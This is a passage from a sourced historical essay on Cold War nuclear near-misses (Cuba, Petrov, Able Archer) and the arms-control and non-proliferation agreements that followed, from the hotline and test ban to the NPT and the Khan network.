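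Sakharov was the only person to object openly at the July meeting, and he then helped to prepare the tests. They included the largest nuclear explosion ever, a 50-megaton blast on 30 October. Time reported that even groups usually angry at the United States protested against Moscow. Kennedy resumed underground testing in September and atmospheric testing the following April. Together the two countries exploded more than 200 devices in the 16 months after the moratorium ended, nearly as many as all three powers had exploded in the atmosphere in the six years to 1958. Public fear of fallout had helped to bring about the moratorium, but it did not stop either government from resuming tests once its generals thought they were falling behind.

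### What nearly went wrong over Cuba

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October and prepared an invasion. Six days later Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

The most dangerous day was 27 October. An American U-2 flying over the North Pole strayed into Soviet airspace, where Soviet fighters tried to intercept it. As the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* recounts, the American fighters that took off to escort it home carried nuclear-tipped missiles instead of their usual weapons. According to HistoryNet, 101 minutes after the plane crossed the border, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara heard that it was missing, and he told Kennedy four minutes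 later. Over Cuba, Soviet officers shot down another U-2 against Khrushchev's orders, killing the pilot. That afternoon McNamara told Kennedy that an invasion was now inevitable, but Kennedy put off a decision.

Neither leader knew about the danger at sea. The Soviet Union had sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the captains had oral instructions to use it if an American attack holed the hull. The US Navy planned to drop small explosive charges to signal submarines to surface. Washington sent the procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the captains later said it never reached them.

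That night one of the submarines, B-59, had to surface to charge its batteries. American planes flew low over it, shone searchlights and fired their cannons around it. The National Security Archive (2022) gives the account of Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines. In his telling, Captain Valentin Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway down. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower and realised that the Americans were signalling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

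In a more dramatic version, which the Council on Foreign Relations repeats, three officers had to agree to fire and one refused. The evidence for either version is second-hand. Ketov was not aboard, and the crew members who confirmed the order to prepare the torpedo did not witness the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident only once, in 1997, and avoided the question of the nuclear weapon. The submarine commanders left the story out of their draft report to Moscow and kept it quiet for decades.

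American leaders also did not know that an invasion force could have met nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Norris (2012), in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, count 158 Soviet nuclear warheads in Cuba. The National Security Archive (2013) reports that 98 of these were for short-range weapons suited to attacking a landing force or the American base at Guantánamo. Soviet leaders were worried enough to cable their commander on 27 October forbidding him to use these weapons without orders. American intelligence never detected the warheads, and McNamara was shocked to learn of the short-range ones at a conference in Havana in 1992.

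The leaders were still frightened by what they did know. Khrushchev told the Czechoslovak leader two days after the settlement that "this time we really were on the verge of war". But in the same conversation, published in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), he claimed victory. Two weeks later a Pentagon study called the crisis "a controlled conflict" and credited the outcome to American threats of force. Its analysts did not know about the missile trade or most of the near-clashes. The submarine incident, now perhaps the most famous near-miss of the crisis, therefore cannot have influenced governments to make the agreements of 1963.

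The crisis also nearly made Cuba a nuclear power. Moscow at first planned to leave the short-range warheads there, and its envoy, Anastas Mikoyan, proposed training Cubans to take over all the remaining Soviet weapons. Fidel Castro wanted to keep the warheads and suggested hiding them in caves. After three weeks of arguments, Mikoyan concluded that the Soviet Union could not control its ally. He suggested telling the Cubans that an unpublished Soviet law prohibited the transfer, and the last warheads left on 1 December. Coming close to destruction made Castro want the weapons more, but the Soviet Union still held them and could refuse to hand them over.

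### The hotline and the test ban

During the crisis, Khrushchev broadcast his terms over Radio Moscow before his letter arrived, and Kennedy used the United Nations to tell Soviet ships where the blockade line was. Both governments had proposed better communications earlier in 1962, the Soviet Union as part of a much larger disarmament plan. In December the United States suggested negotiating a link between capitals separately. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), signed on 20 June, established the hotline, a pair of teleprinters connected by cable through London and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* describes the timing, so soon after the crisis, as no coincidence. The United States used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to prevent the Soviet Union from misunderstanding the American fleet's movements.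 The hotline would not have helped with B-59, because it connected heads of government and not the officers who held the weapons.

The crisis influenced the test ban less directly. The U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history, records that both leaders mentioned arms control in the messages that ended the crisis. "Perhaps now, as we step back from danger, we can together make real progress," Kennedy wrote. Khrushchev then offered two or three inspections a year, believing that an American negotiator had already accepted that number. The Americans said the negotiator had mentioned eight to ten. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, but the two sides never agreed on a number.

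They avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out of the ban. The United States had proposed such a ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected it until late spring 1963. He changed his position after the leaders exchanged secret messages and Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech in June. The final negotiations in Moscow took ten days, and the three powers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963.

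Fear of war was only one motive for the test ban. Sakharov had been urging Soviet leaders to accept a limited ban because of fallout. Kennedy wanted to slow the bomb's spread, and warned that March that 15 to 25 countries might have it in the 1970s. He worried most about China and told his envoy to explore joint action with Moscow against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. The missile crisis probably made both leaders more willing to settle, but the ban they agreed on did not require Khrushchev to admit inspectors.

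### What the treaty left legal

The treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders. According to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), underground tests by both superpowers sometimes leaked radioactive material across borders, but under a "gentlemen's agreement" neither criticised the other publicly.

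France and China refused to sign the treaty. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, France had long maintained that it would test until the existing powers agreed to disarm. It continued atmospheric testing until 1974. China tested its first bomb, in the atmosphere, 14 months after the signing and continued atmospheric testing until 1980.

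The treaty largely ended fallout from the two biggest testers, the United States and the Soviet Union, and Burr and Montford call this an important success for public health. But it did not stop either country from developing weapons. The US Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on conditions that included continued testing, and the Pentagon was preparing larger underground explosions in the month it was signed. In total, the United States carried out about 800 of its roughly 1,030 tests underground, and the Soviet Union about 500 of its 715. Most of these underground tests came after the treaty.

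Khrushchev had predicted something similar when he defended his own tests to Nehru in 1961. He said a ban would be a "sleeping pill" for the public, who would think all was well while the factories went on making bombs. He was making excuses, but many people did lose their most immediate reason to protest once the fallout was gone.

Fear led states that already had the bomb to agree to the hotline and the test ban, which reduced dangers both sides shared but did not remove any warheads. In the terms of the earlier race model, the two states lowered the chance of a common catastrophe without giving up the prize. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI policy, argues that these narrow measures became the basis for broader agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Within two months of the crisis, the American secretary of state had begun the talks that eventually led to that treaty,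 which gives the argument some support. But those talks began before either of the 1963 agreements existed, so the crisis itself may deserve more of the credit.

### Latin America's nuclear-free zone

The crisis strengthened support for a regional ban on nuclear weapons among Latin American countries, none of which had the bomb. Brazil proposed a nuclear-free zone for Latin America at the United Nations in the autumn of 1962, and the following April the presidents of Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico announced that they would seek a treaty. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which countries began signing in Mexico City in February 1967, bans its members from making or acquiring nuclear weapons and from hosting another country's, as Cuba had done. In a separate protocol, the five nuclear powers of the time eventually promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members.

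The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, is the clearest case from the period of a nuclear scare leading states to renounce the bomb. Most of them gave up little, because they had no weapons programme to abandon. Argentina and Brazil, the two most capable of building a bomb, later ran secret uranium-enrichment programmes and were not fully bound by the treaty until 1994. Cuba joined last, in 2002.

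### The stockpiles after Cuba

The superpowers went on building. Kristensen and Norris put the American stockpile in 1962 at more than 25,500 warheads and the Soviet one at about 3,350. These are approximate figures for that year and for the years in which each stockpile peaked:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 25,500 | 3,350 |
| 1967 (American peak) | 31,000 | 8,000 |
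| 1986 (Soviet peak) | 23,000 | 40,000 |

The combined American and Soviet nuclear stockpile more than doubled between 1962 and 1986. The American decline after 1967 came mainly from retiring older weapons, not from any agreement with Moscow.

Some evidence suggests that the crisis spurred the Soviet build-up. Kristensen and Norris write that the crisis encouraged the development of quick-reaction weapons able to threaten the other side's nuclear forces. The American diplomat Charles Bohlen recalled in his memoirs that Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, had warned an American negotiator after the crisis that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. Soviet leaders who believed they had backed down because they were weaker had an obvious reason to build up their forces.

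But Bohlen's story is second-hand, and the build-up was already under way. By common estimates, the Soviet stockpile roughly doubled between 1960 and 1962. Thirteen months before the crisis, Khrushchev had told Nehru that without a disarmament treaty the Soviet Union would arm itself "to the teeth" and should be stronger than its opponents. The crisis may have strengthened that resolve or shaped the kinds of missiles the Soviet Union built, but with about one-eighth as many warheads as the United States, it would probably have kept building anyway.

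## The false alarms of 1979 to 1983 and the missile treaty of 1987

People around the world knew about the Cuban missile crisis while it was happening. The best-known near-misses of the next two decades ended within minutes or days, and the public did not hear of two of them for years. A near-miss that stays secret can influence the few officials who know about it, but not public opinion.

| Date | Event | When the public learned |
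|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A simulated attack appeared on live American warning screens | Within days |
| 3 and 6 June 1980 | A faulty chip produced reports of incoming missiles | Within days |
| 26 September 1983 | A Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight for missiles | 1993 |
| November 1983 | Soviet air units went on alert during a NATO exercise | 1988 |

### Two American computer errors

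On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, showed a mass Soviet strike, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) attributes the false alarm to software for testing NORAD's computers, which somehow sent a simulated attack to the live display. Engineers could not reproduce the fault. Newspapers had reported that someone loaded a training tape by mistake.

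Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Within a minute of the alarm, officers at other headquarters noticed that the satellites and radars themselves were detecting nothing. An emergency conference judged the alarm false in under six minutes. Brown was concerned about the errors but found the episode reassuring overall, because people had overridden the machine. He also told Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had ruled out a repeat.

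The story leaked almost at once. On 14 November the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that parts of his message were "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, thought this wording was gratuitously insulting. He also warned that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and said the complacency about them disturbed him.

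The next year a different fault caused more false alarms. NORAD's computers routinely sent out messages showing that 000 missiles had been launched. On 3 June 1980 some of the zeros turned into twos, so the messages showed first 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Three days later, while NORAD was running the system to find the cause, the fault recurred. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, although Brown admitted to Carter that tests could not make the suspect circuit fail again. An earlier alert, on 28 May, became public only when the National Security Archive published Brown's memo in 2012.

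The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials blamed a chip or a tape to avoid asking whether the whole warning organisation was prone to such accidents. The public knew about these alarms, but no agreement followed. American-Soviet relations were already deteriorating, and in December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The way each alarm ended also weakened it as a warning, because anyone who trusted the system could say it had worked.

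### Petrov's decision

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one missile from a base in Montana, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow, decided that the alarm was false. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) gives his reasons. His briefings had told him to expect a massive attack, not five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later found that a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflecting off cloud tops for missile launches.

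Petrov's superiors knew that night, because the alerts went automatically to the Soviet General Staff. They praised him at first, then reprimanded him for not keeping his logbook up to date. Even his wife did not know what he had done. Sources disagree about when the secret came out. The Moscow Times (2024) says 1993, while Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* says 1998. The earlier date is more likely, because Petrov's former commander, Yury Votintsev, described the alarm in a Russian military history journal in 1993. The alarm became widely known only in the late 1990s (Smith, 2017, *Stanislav Petrov*). The Soviet Union no longer existed by then, so the news came too late to influence public opinion during the Cold War arms race.

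### How dangerous was Able Archer?

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters rehearsed the orders for moving from conventional to nuclear war. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were at their worst in years. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and new American nuclear missiles were about to arrive in Western Europe.

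During the exercise, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, saw a report about the East German units on 5 November and advised his commander not to raise the American alert in response. A second report, which reached him only in December, described an entire Soviet air army on an alert that included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". In a 1989 memo, published by the National Security Archive, Perroots wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known this at the time.

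The public first heard of the episode in 1988, from a book about Soviet defectors. It relied on Oleg Gordievsky, an officer in the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, who had spied for Britain. He said the exercise had brought Moscow close to panic. Perroots's memo then led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel, to review the evidence. Its secret report of February 1990 concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The government declassified the report in October 2015, more than a decade after its release was requested. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes the report as the strongest evidence that the danger was real.

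The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, disagrees. He finds that most accounts of the scare depend, directly or indirectly, on Gordievsky, and that American beliefs about Soviet fears are poor evidence of what Soviet leaders thought. He uses East German, Czechoslovak and other Eastern archives to show that the Soviet bloc's intelligence services recognised that the exercise was not preparation for an attack. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise began simulating the use of nuclear weapons, when a frightened government would have been most alert. When the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, next met on 15 November, it discussed only domestic matters. Miles also argues that generals who expected a surprise attack would hardly have accepted the word of one officer, Petrov, that the alarm was false.

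Soviet documents that the National Security Archive published in 2018 point the other way, including warnings at Politburo level in the autumn of 1983 about the risk of war from NATO exercises. But a general fear of war does not show a belief that this exercise was an attack, and Miles has the better evidence on that narrower question. The alert itself is harder to dismiss because, according to the report that reached Perroots, the head of the Soviet air force ordered it. The most credible danger is therefore that NATO might have responded with its own alert, and that each side would then have reacted to the other. According to the State Department's official history in 2021, the reason for the Soviet reaction "remains unclear". In 2025, according to the National Security Archive, the department removed those pages, including Perroots's memo, without public notice.

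Able Archer may have influenced President Reagan even though voters knew nothing about it. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them nobody intended it. In June 1984, after reading a CIA summary of Soviet preparations, he called the events "really scary". But Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser at the time, said in 1988 that Reagan had always planned to build up American strength in his first term and return to diplomacy in his second. The diary shows that Reagan took Soviet fear more seriously than McFarlane remembered, but it doesn't show that this fear changed his plans.

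### A scare on television

*The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, reached far more people than any of the real near-misses. The American network ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983, nine days after Able Archer ended. It follows ordinary families in Kansas and Missouri through a Soviet attack and the radiation sickness afterwards. The lowest estimates of its audience are just over 80 million, and Lowry's *How 'The Day After' brought Americans together* gives a figure of more than 100 million.

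Reagan had seen the film in advance. In his *Diary Entry* for 10 October, Reagan (1983) called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". People often quote these words as evidence that the film changed his mind. In the next lines, which Mental Floss reprints, he concluded that the country must do everything possible to keep a deterrent and ensure that nuclear war never happened. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the film and the other events of that autumn led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. Gizmodo concludes that Reagan thought the film supported his existing policy. His diary fits Gizmodo's reading better, since he believed he was already building a deterrent.

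Anti-nuclear groups had prepared viewing parties, discussion guides and vigils to use the broadcast to build support for a freeze on nuclear weapons. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports a telephone survey of Americans conducted that evening, before and after the film. Views on armaments and nuclear war hardly changed, and no new movement appeared. The one surprise was that Reagan gained support, which the researchers explained as people rallying behind their president.

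In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) questioned people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They asked about feelings and intentions as well as policy, and found larger effects. After the broadcast, people had nuclear war more on their minds, and more of them, especially viewers, intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities. But they also felt less able to make a difference. Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched, so the publicity probably contributed. The two studies are compatible, because someone can become more frightened of nuclear war without changing their mind about which policy prevents it. The film may also have come late, since Powell notes that Americans' fear of an imminent nuclear war had peaked in surveys in 1982.

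The deployment of the missiles still went ahead. Two days after the broadcast, the West German parliament voted to accept them, even though October had seen some of the largest demonstrations in the country's history. On 23 November, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on limiting such weapons.

### Why the 1987 treaty succeeded

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO decided in December 1979 to deploy 572 American missiles there from 1983 unless negotiations made them unnecessary. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel them if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, a proposal known as the zero option. Brezhnev and his next two successors refused.

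On 8 December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It went further than the zero option by banning all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the end of May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet. The treaty also let each country inspect the other's bases, a measure Soviet leaders had rejected as spying during the test-ban talks. It did not require either side to destroy the warheads' fissile material.

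Gorbachev's rise to power in March 1985 best explains the timing of the treaty. The American missiles had been arriving for more than a year by then without changing Soviet policy. Gorbachev at first tied any deal to limits on Reagan's planned missile defences, and this condition helped wreck the summit at Reykjavik in October 1986. He dropped it in February 1987, and the two sides signed the treaty within ten months.

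Gorbachev wanted this deal because of the missiles the United States had deployed. Miles quotes Votintsev calling them a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple", because Soviet planners thought the fastest could hit the city within minutes. Once they were in place, the United States had something to trade. The Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States in exchange for removing a threat that its own SS-20s could not counter.

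Economic strain also mattered, but less directly, by giving Gorbachev a reason to seek better relations with Washington in general. American intelligence estimated Soviet military spending at 15 to 17% of national output, and oil prices collapsed in 1986. Before Reykjavik, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the country would lose another round of the arms race. But scrapping medium-range missiles saved little money, and he did not announce large cuts to the armed forces until December 1988.

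Fear of nuclear war influenced the treaty mostly indirectly. Protest in Western Europe did not stop the deployment, but it had given NATO governments a strong reason to offer negotiations and Reagan a reason to propose the zero option. An essay on E-International Relations credits the peace movements, along with the change of Soviet leadership, with ending the crisis. Gorbachev also saw the danger demonstrated in the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. In a televised address that May, he said the accident had shown what an abyss a nuclear war would open. The accident probably strengthened his convictions, but he had already proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons that January.

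### Arms control since 1987

Larger agreements followed, beginning in 1991 with the first treaty to cut long-range weapons. Both countries also made deep cuts without treaties. Each had held tens of thousands of warheads in 1986, but by 2025 the American stockpile had fallen to roughly 3,700 and the Russian one to about 4,300.

The 1987 treaty ended on 2 August 2019, when the United States withdrew. It had accused Russia of deploying a cruise missile, the 9M729, with a range the treaty banned, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that the treaty did not bind China, which had built many such missiles. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and in August 2025 it dropped its promise not to deploy such weapons first.

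New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would respect the limits. The treaty could be extended only once, and the two governments had already done so in 2021. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, so any further restraint would be voluntary, like the testing moratorium of 1958.

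## India's 1974 test and the limits on nuclear spread

Nine countries have nuclear weapons 81 years after Hiroshima, far fewer than most experts once expected. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that a weapon always spreads after someone demonstrates it.

### What the forecasters expected

On 21 March 1963, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still hoped for a test ban. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He added that a president in the 1970s might face a world with as many as 25.

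His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a secret study on the subject a month earlier. According to Asterisk, the study forecast that eight more states would have the bomb by 1973, and that many more would follow soon afterwards as the cost fell to between a half and a fifth of its earlier level.

American intelligence agencies made a new forecast in August 1974, three months after India's first nuclear test. They judged that Israel already had nuclear weapons and that India would probably build some in secret, according to the summary in the Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate 4–1–74*. They also discussed nine other candidates for nuclear weapons.

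| Forecast | Later built the bomb | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| McNamara's study, 1963 | China, India, Israel, South Africa | Australia, Japan, Sweden, West Germany |
| Intelligence estimate, 1974 | Pakistan, South Africa | Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, South Korea, Spain, Taiwan |

Half of the states on McNamara's list eventually built a bomb, though only China and Israel had one by 1973. Of the nine candidates on the 1974 list, two built one. North Korea, the newest nuclear state, is on neither list.

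Early forecasters mostly assumed that any country able to build a bomb would do so. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country physically able to build one had yet resisted the temptation. By 1974 American intelligence agencies no longer assumed this. They wrote that politics would matter most, and that West Germany, Sweden, Canada and Italy could all have built a bomb more easily than India or Israel. Air force and naval intelligence saw a strong chance that Japan would build one, but the other agencies did not.

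Kennedy's warning was also conditional. While arguing for a treaty, he said the number of nuclear powers would rise "unless we are successful". The low number today could mean that he was wrong about what governments wanted, or that the measures he and his successors adopted worked.

### The bargain in the treaty

The main measure was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It has different rules for nuclear-weapon states and all other countries. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, a nuclear-weapon state is one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the first five nuclear powers meet this definition.

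Those five promised not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. They also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect its nuclear material. In return, these members kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the countries that had it agreed to share it. The treaty was to last 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

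The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). France and China did not join until 1992. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa also stayed out for decades, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. North Korea, the only state to have left, joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003, and tested a bomb in October 2006.

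Apart from North Korea, every country that built a bomb after 1970 did so outside the treaty. This could mean that the treaty restrained its members, or that governments planning to build a bomb chose not to sign.

#### How inspections work

A member first declares the types and amounts of nuclear material it has. The IAEA then checks that the declaration is correct and complete, according to the Arms Control Association. Inspectors audit records, measure samples, and leave seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. In 2023, the IAEA carried out 3,136 field checks and maintained 1,376 cameras.

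Inspectors concentrate on fissile material because the last stage of making a bomb is easy to hide. Allison and Herzog (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that a state can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory.

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Missing material on that scale can be hard to notice at a large plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors therefore have to rely on cameras and seals as well as material records.

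A worse weakness was that the agency mainly checked what governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a large secret weapons programme. North Korea's declarations also turned out to be incomplete. In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more sites to look for undeclared work (Iran Watch hosts the agency's explanation of the change). The protocol is voluntary. By the end of 2024, 137 states had both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, and 47 had only a safeguards agreement, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

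### The test of May 1974

India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, and the United States had provided heavy water to run it. Both countries were promoting civilian nuclear power abroad, the Americans through the Atoms for Peace programme. India had promised Canada it would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not provide for international inspections.

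India said it had kept this promise because the test was a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The claim sounded less absurd then than it does now, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both experimented with nuclear explosives for digging and mining. India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test did not violate it. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days.

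China's first nuclear test, in 1964, had helped to push India towards its own bomb. China had defeated India in a border war two years earlier. But India was slow to turn its device into an arsenal. A memo that accompanied the Director of Central Intelligence's *Prospects for an Indian Nuclear Force* (1974) reported in June that India was considering military uses but had not firmly committed to a weapons programme. The August estimate predicted that once India started making weapons, it would probably be unable to resist pressure for an open and substantial programme. India did not test again until May 1998.

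#### The suppliers tighten their rules

Exporting governments had now seen a customer use a research reactor to make a bomb. The treaty already required its members to sell nuclear equipment only under inspection, but it did not list the equipment. A committee of exporters had been working on a list since 1971 and published it in September 1974.

The committee could not bind France, which was a major exporter and had not signed the treaty. The United States therefore brought France into separate talks in London, along with the Soviet Union, Britain, Canada, Japan and West Germany. These talks grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In its first guidelines, published in 1978, the group asked members to be especially cautious about selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. The guidelines are voluntary, and each member enforces them through its own export laws.

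France had agreed to sell plutonium-extraction plants to South Korea and Pakistan. Under American pressure, South Korea cancelled its purchase in 1976 and France backed out of the Pakistani contract in 1978. After the discoveries in Iraq, the Nuclear Suppliers Group extended its controls in 1992 to equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses. It also began requiring buyers to accept inspections of all their nuclear sites. In 2008, at American urging, it exempted India from this requirement, so the country whose test had prompted the group's creation could import reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons.

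#### Pakistan presses on

In December 1971 Pakistan lost a war with India and with it the eastern half of the country, which became Bangladesh. The next month its leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, ordered work on a bomb. The programme was already under way when India tested its device in 1974, but the test made it more urgent and led an unusually useful volunteer to come forward.

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium with centrifuges. After the Indian test he wrote to Bhutto to offer his help, and at the end of 1975 he went home with copied centrifuge designs and the names of the companies that made the parts. Pakistan bought many of the components in Europe piece by piece, often before export lists covered them. By most accounts it could build a bomb by the mid-1980s. American analysts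 had estimated in 1974 that Pakistan would need at least a decade, which was about right even though they could not have known about Khan.

### The Khan network

From the late 1980s, Khan and his associates sold Iran, North Korea and Libya what Pakistan had learned. Libya ordered an entire enrichment plant and received drawings of a bomb. Middlemen in several countries found the parts, a workshop in Malaysia made some of them, and many shipments passed through Dubai.

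In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy. Libya announced in December that it was giving up its programme, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February.

Asterisk judges that the controls on nuclear trade held up surprisingly well against Khan's network. That is generous, since Khan traded for some 15 years before anyone stopped him. But designs and purchased parts were not enough for his customers, who still had to produce fissile material. Libya had money, bomb drawings and thousands of components, but never got an enrichment plant working. Iran took about two decades from its first purchase to enrich uranium on a large scale. North Korea built bombs, but the first ones used plutonium from its own reactor.

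### Why so few countries built the bomb

#### Allies who offered protection and made threats

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of the troops that protected his country. American officials discovered it and warned that it would put both the alliance and loans for nuclear power stations at risk. Canada held up a reactor sale until South Korea ratified the treaty, which it did in April 1975. South Korea gave up the French plant the following January.

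Taiwan had ratified the treaty in 1970, but in their 1974 estimate the American intelligence agencies concluded that it was running its nuclear programme "with a weapon option clearly in mind". They thought that Taiwan could make a device in about five years, and that its decision would depend heavily on whether the United States continued to protect the island. The United States pressured Taiwan into ending its plutonium work in the late 1970s, but Taiwan later resumed it. In January 1988 a senior scientist who had been informing the CIA defected, and the United States forced Taiwan to stop permanently.

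The treaty alone had not stopped Taiwan. The United States succeeded in both cases because it was each country's main protector and was willing to use that leverage. It was less consistent with Pakistan, cutting off aid in 1979 over the enrichment programme, then restoring it when it needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Protection also does not always remove the desire for a bomb, since Britain and France both tested theirs as members of NATO.

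#### Denying the materials

Libya is the best example of a state that wanted a bomb and could not make one. It had few engineers and little industry, so it depended on foreign sellers for almost everything. Denying supplies worked less well against Pakistan, which had capable scientists and could find substitutes for what it could not buy.

Using force to deny a state nuclear materials has a mixed record. Israel bombed a French-built reactor in Iraq in 1981, and Iraq then put far more effort into enriching uranium in secret. Inspectors and the Gulf War ended that programme ten years later.

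West Germany, Sweden, Canada and Italy, among the most capable countries without nuclear weapons, had the technology and money to build them. No supplier could have stopped them for long, so denying them supplies cannot explain why they didn't build a bomb. The American agencies believed they refrained because their publics strongly opposed nuclear weapons, and because a bomb might provoke an attack and would offend vital allies.

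#### Cost

Sweden worked towards a nuclear bomb for about two decades after 1945. It had uranium, reactors and skilled engineers, but abandoned the effort in the 1960s, partly because of public opposition and partly because nuclear weapons would have taken money from the conventional forces its military also wanted.

Yet Pakistan and North Korea were much poorer than Sweden and paid for the bomb anyway. Bhutto said in 1965 that Pakistanis would eat grass if necessary. Cost seems to have deterred mainly governments that did not think their survival depended on the weapon.

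#### A change in politics

South Africa is the only country that built its own nuclear weapons and then gave up all of them. According to the 1974 estimate, South Africa would probably start a weapons programme if it saw a serious threat emerging in Africa, but such a threat was highly unlikely in the 1970s. The next year, Cuban troops arrived in Angola, which bordered territory that South Africa controlled. South Africa eventually built six bombs.

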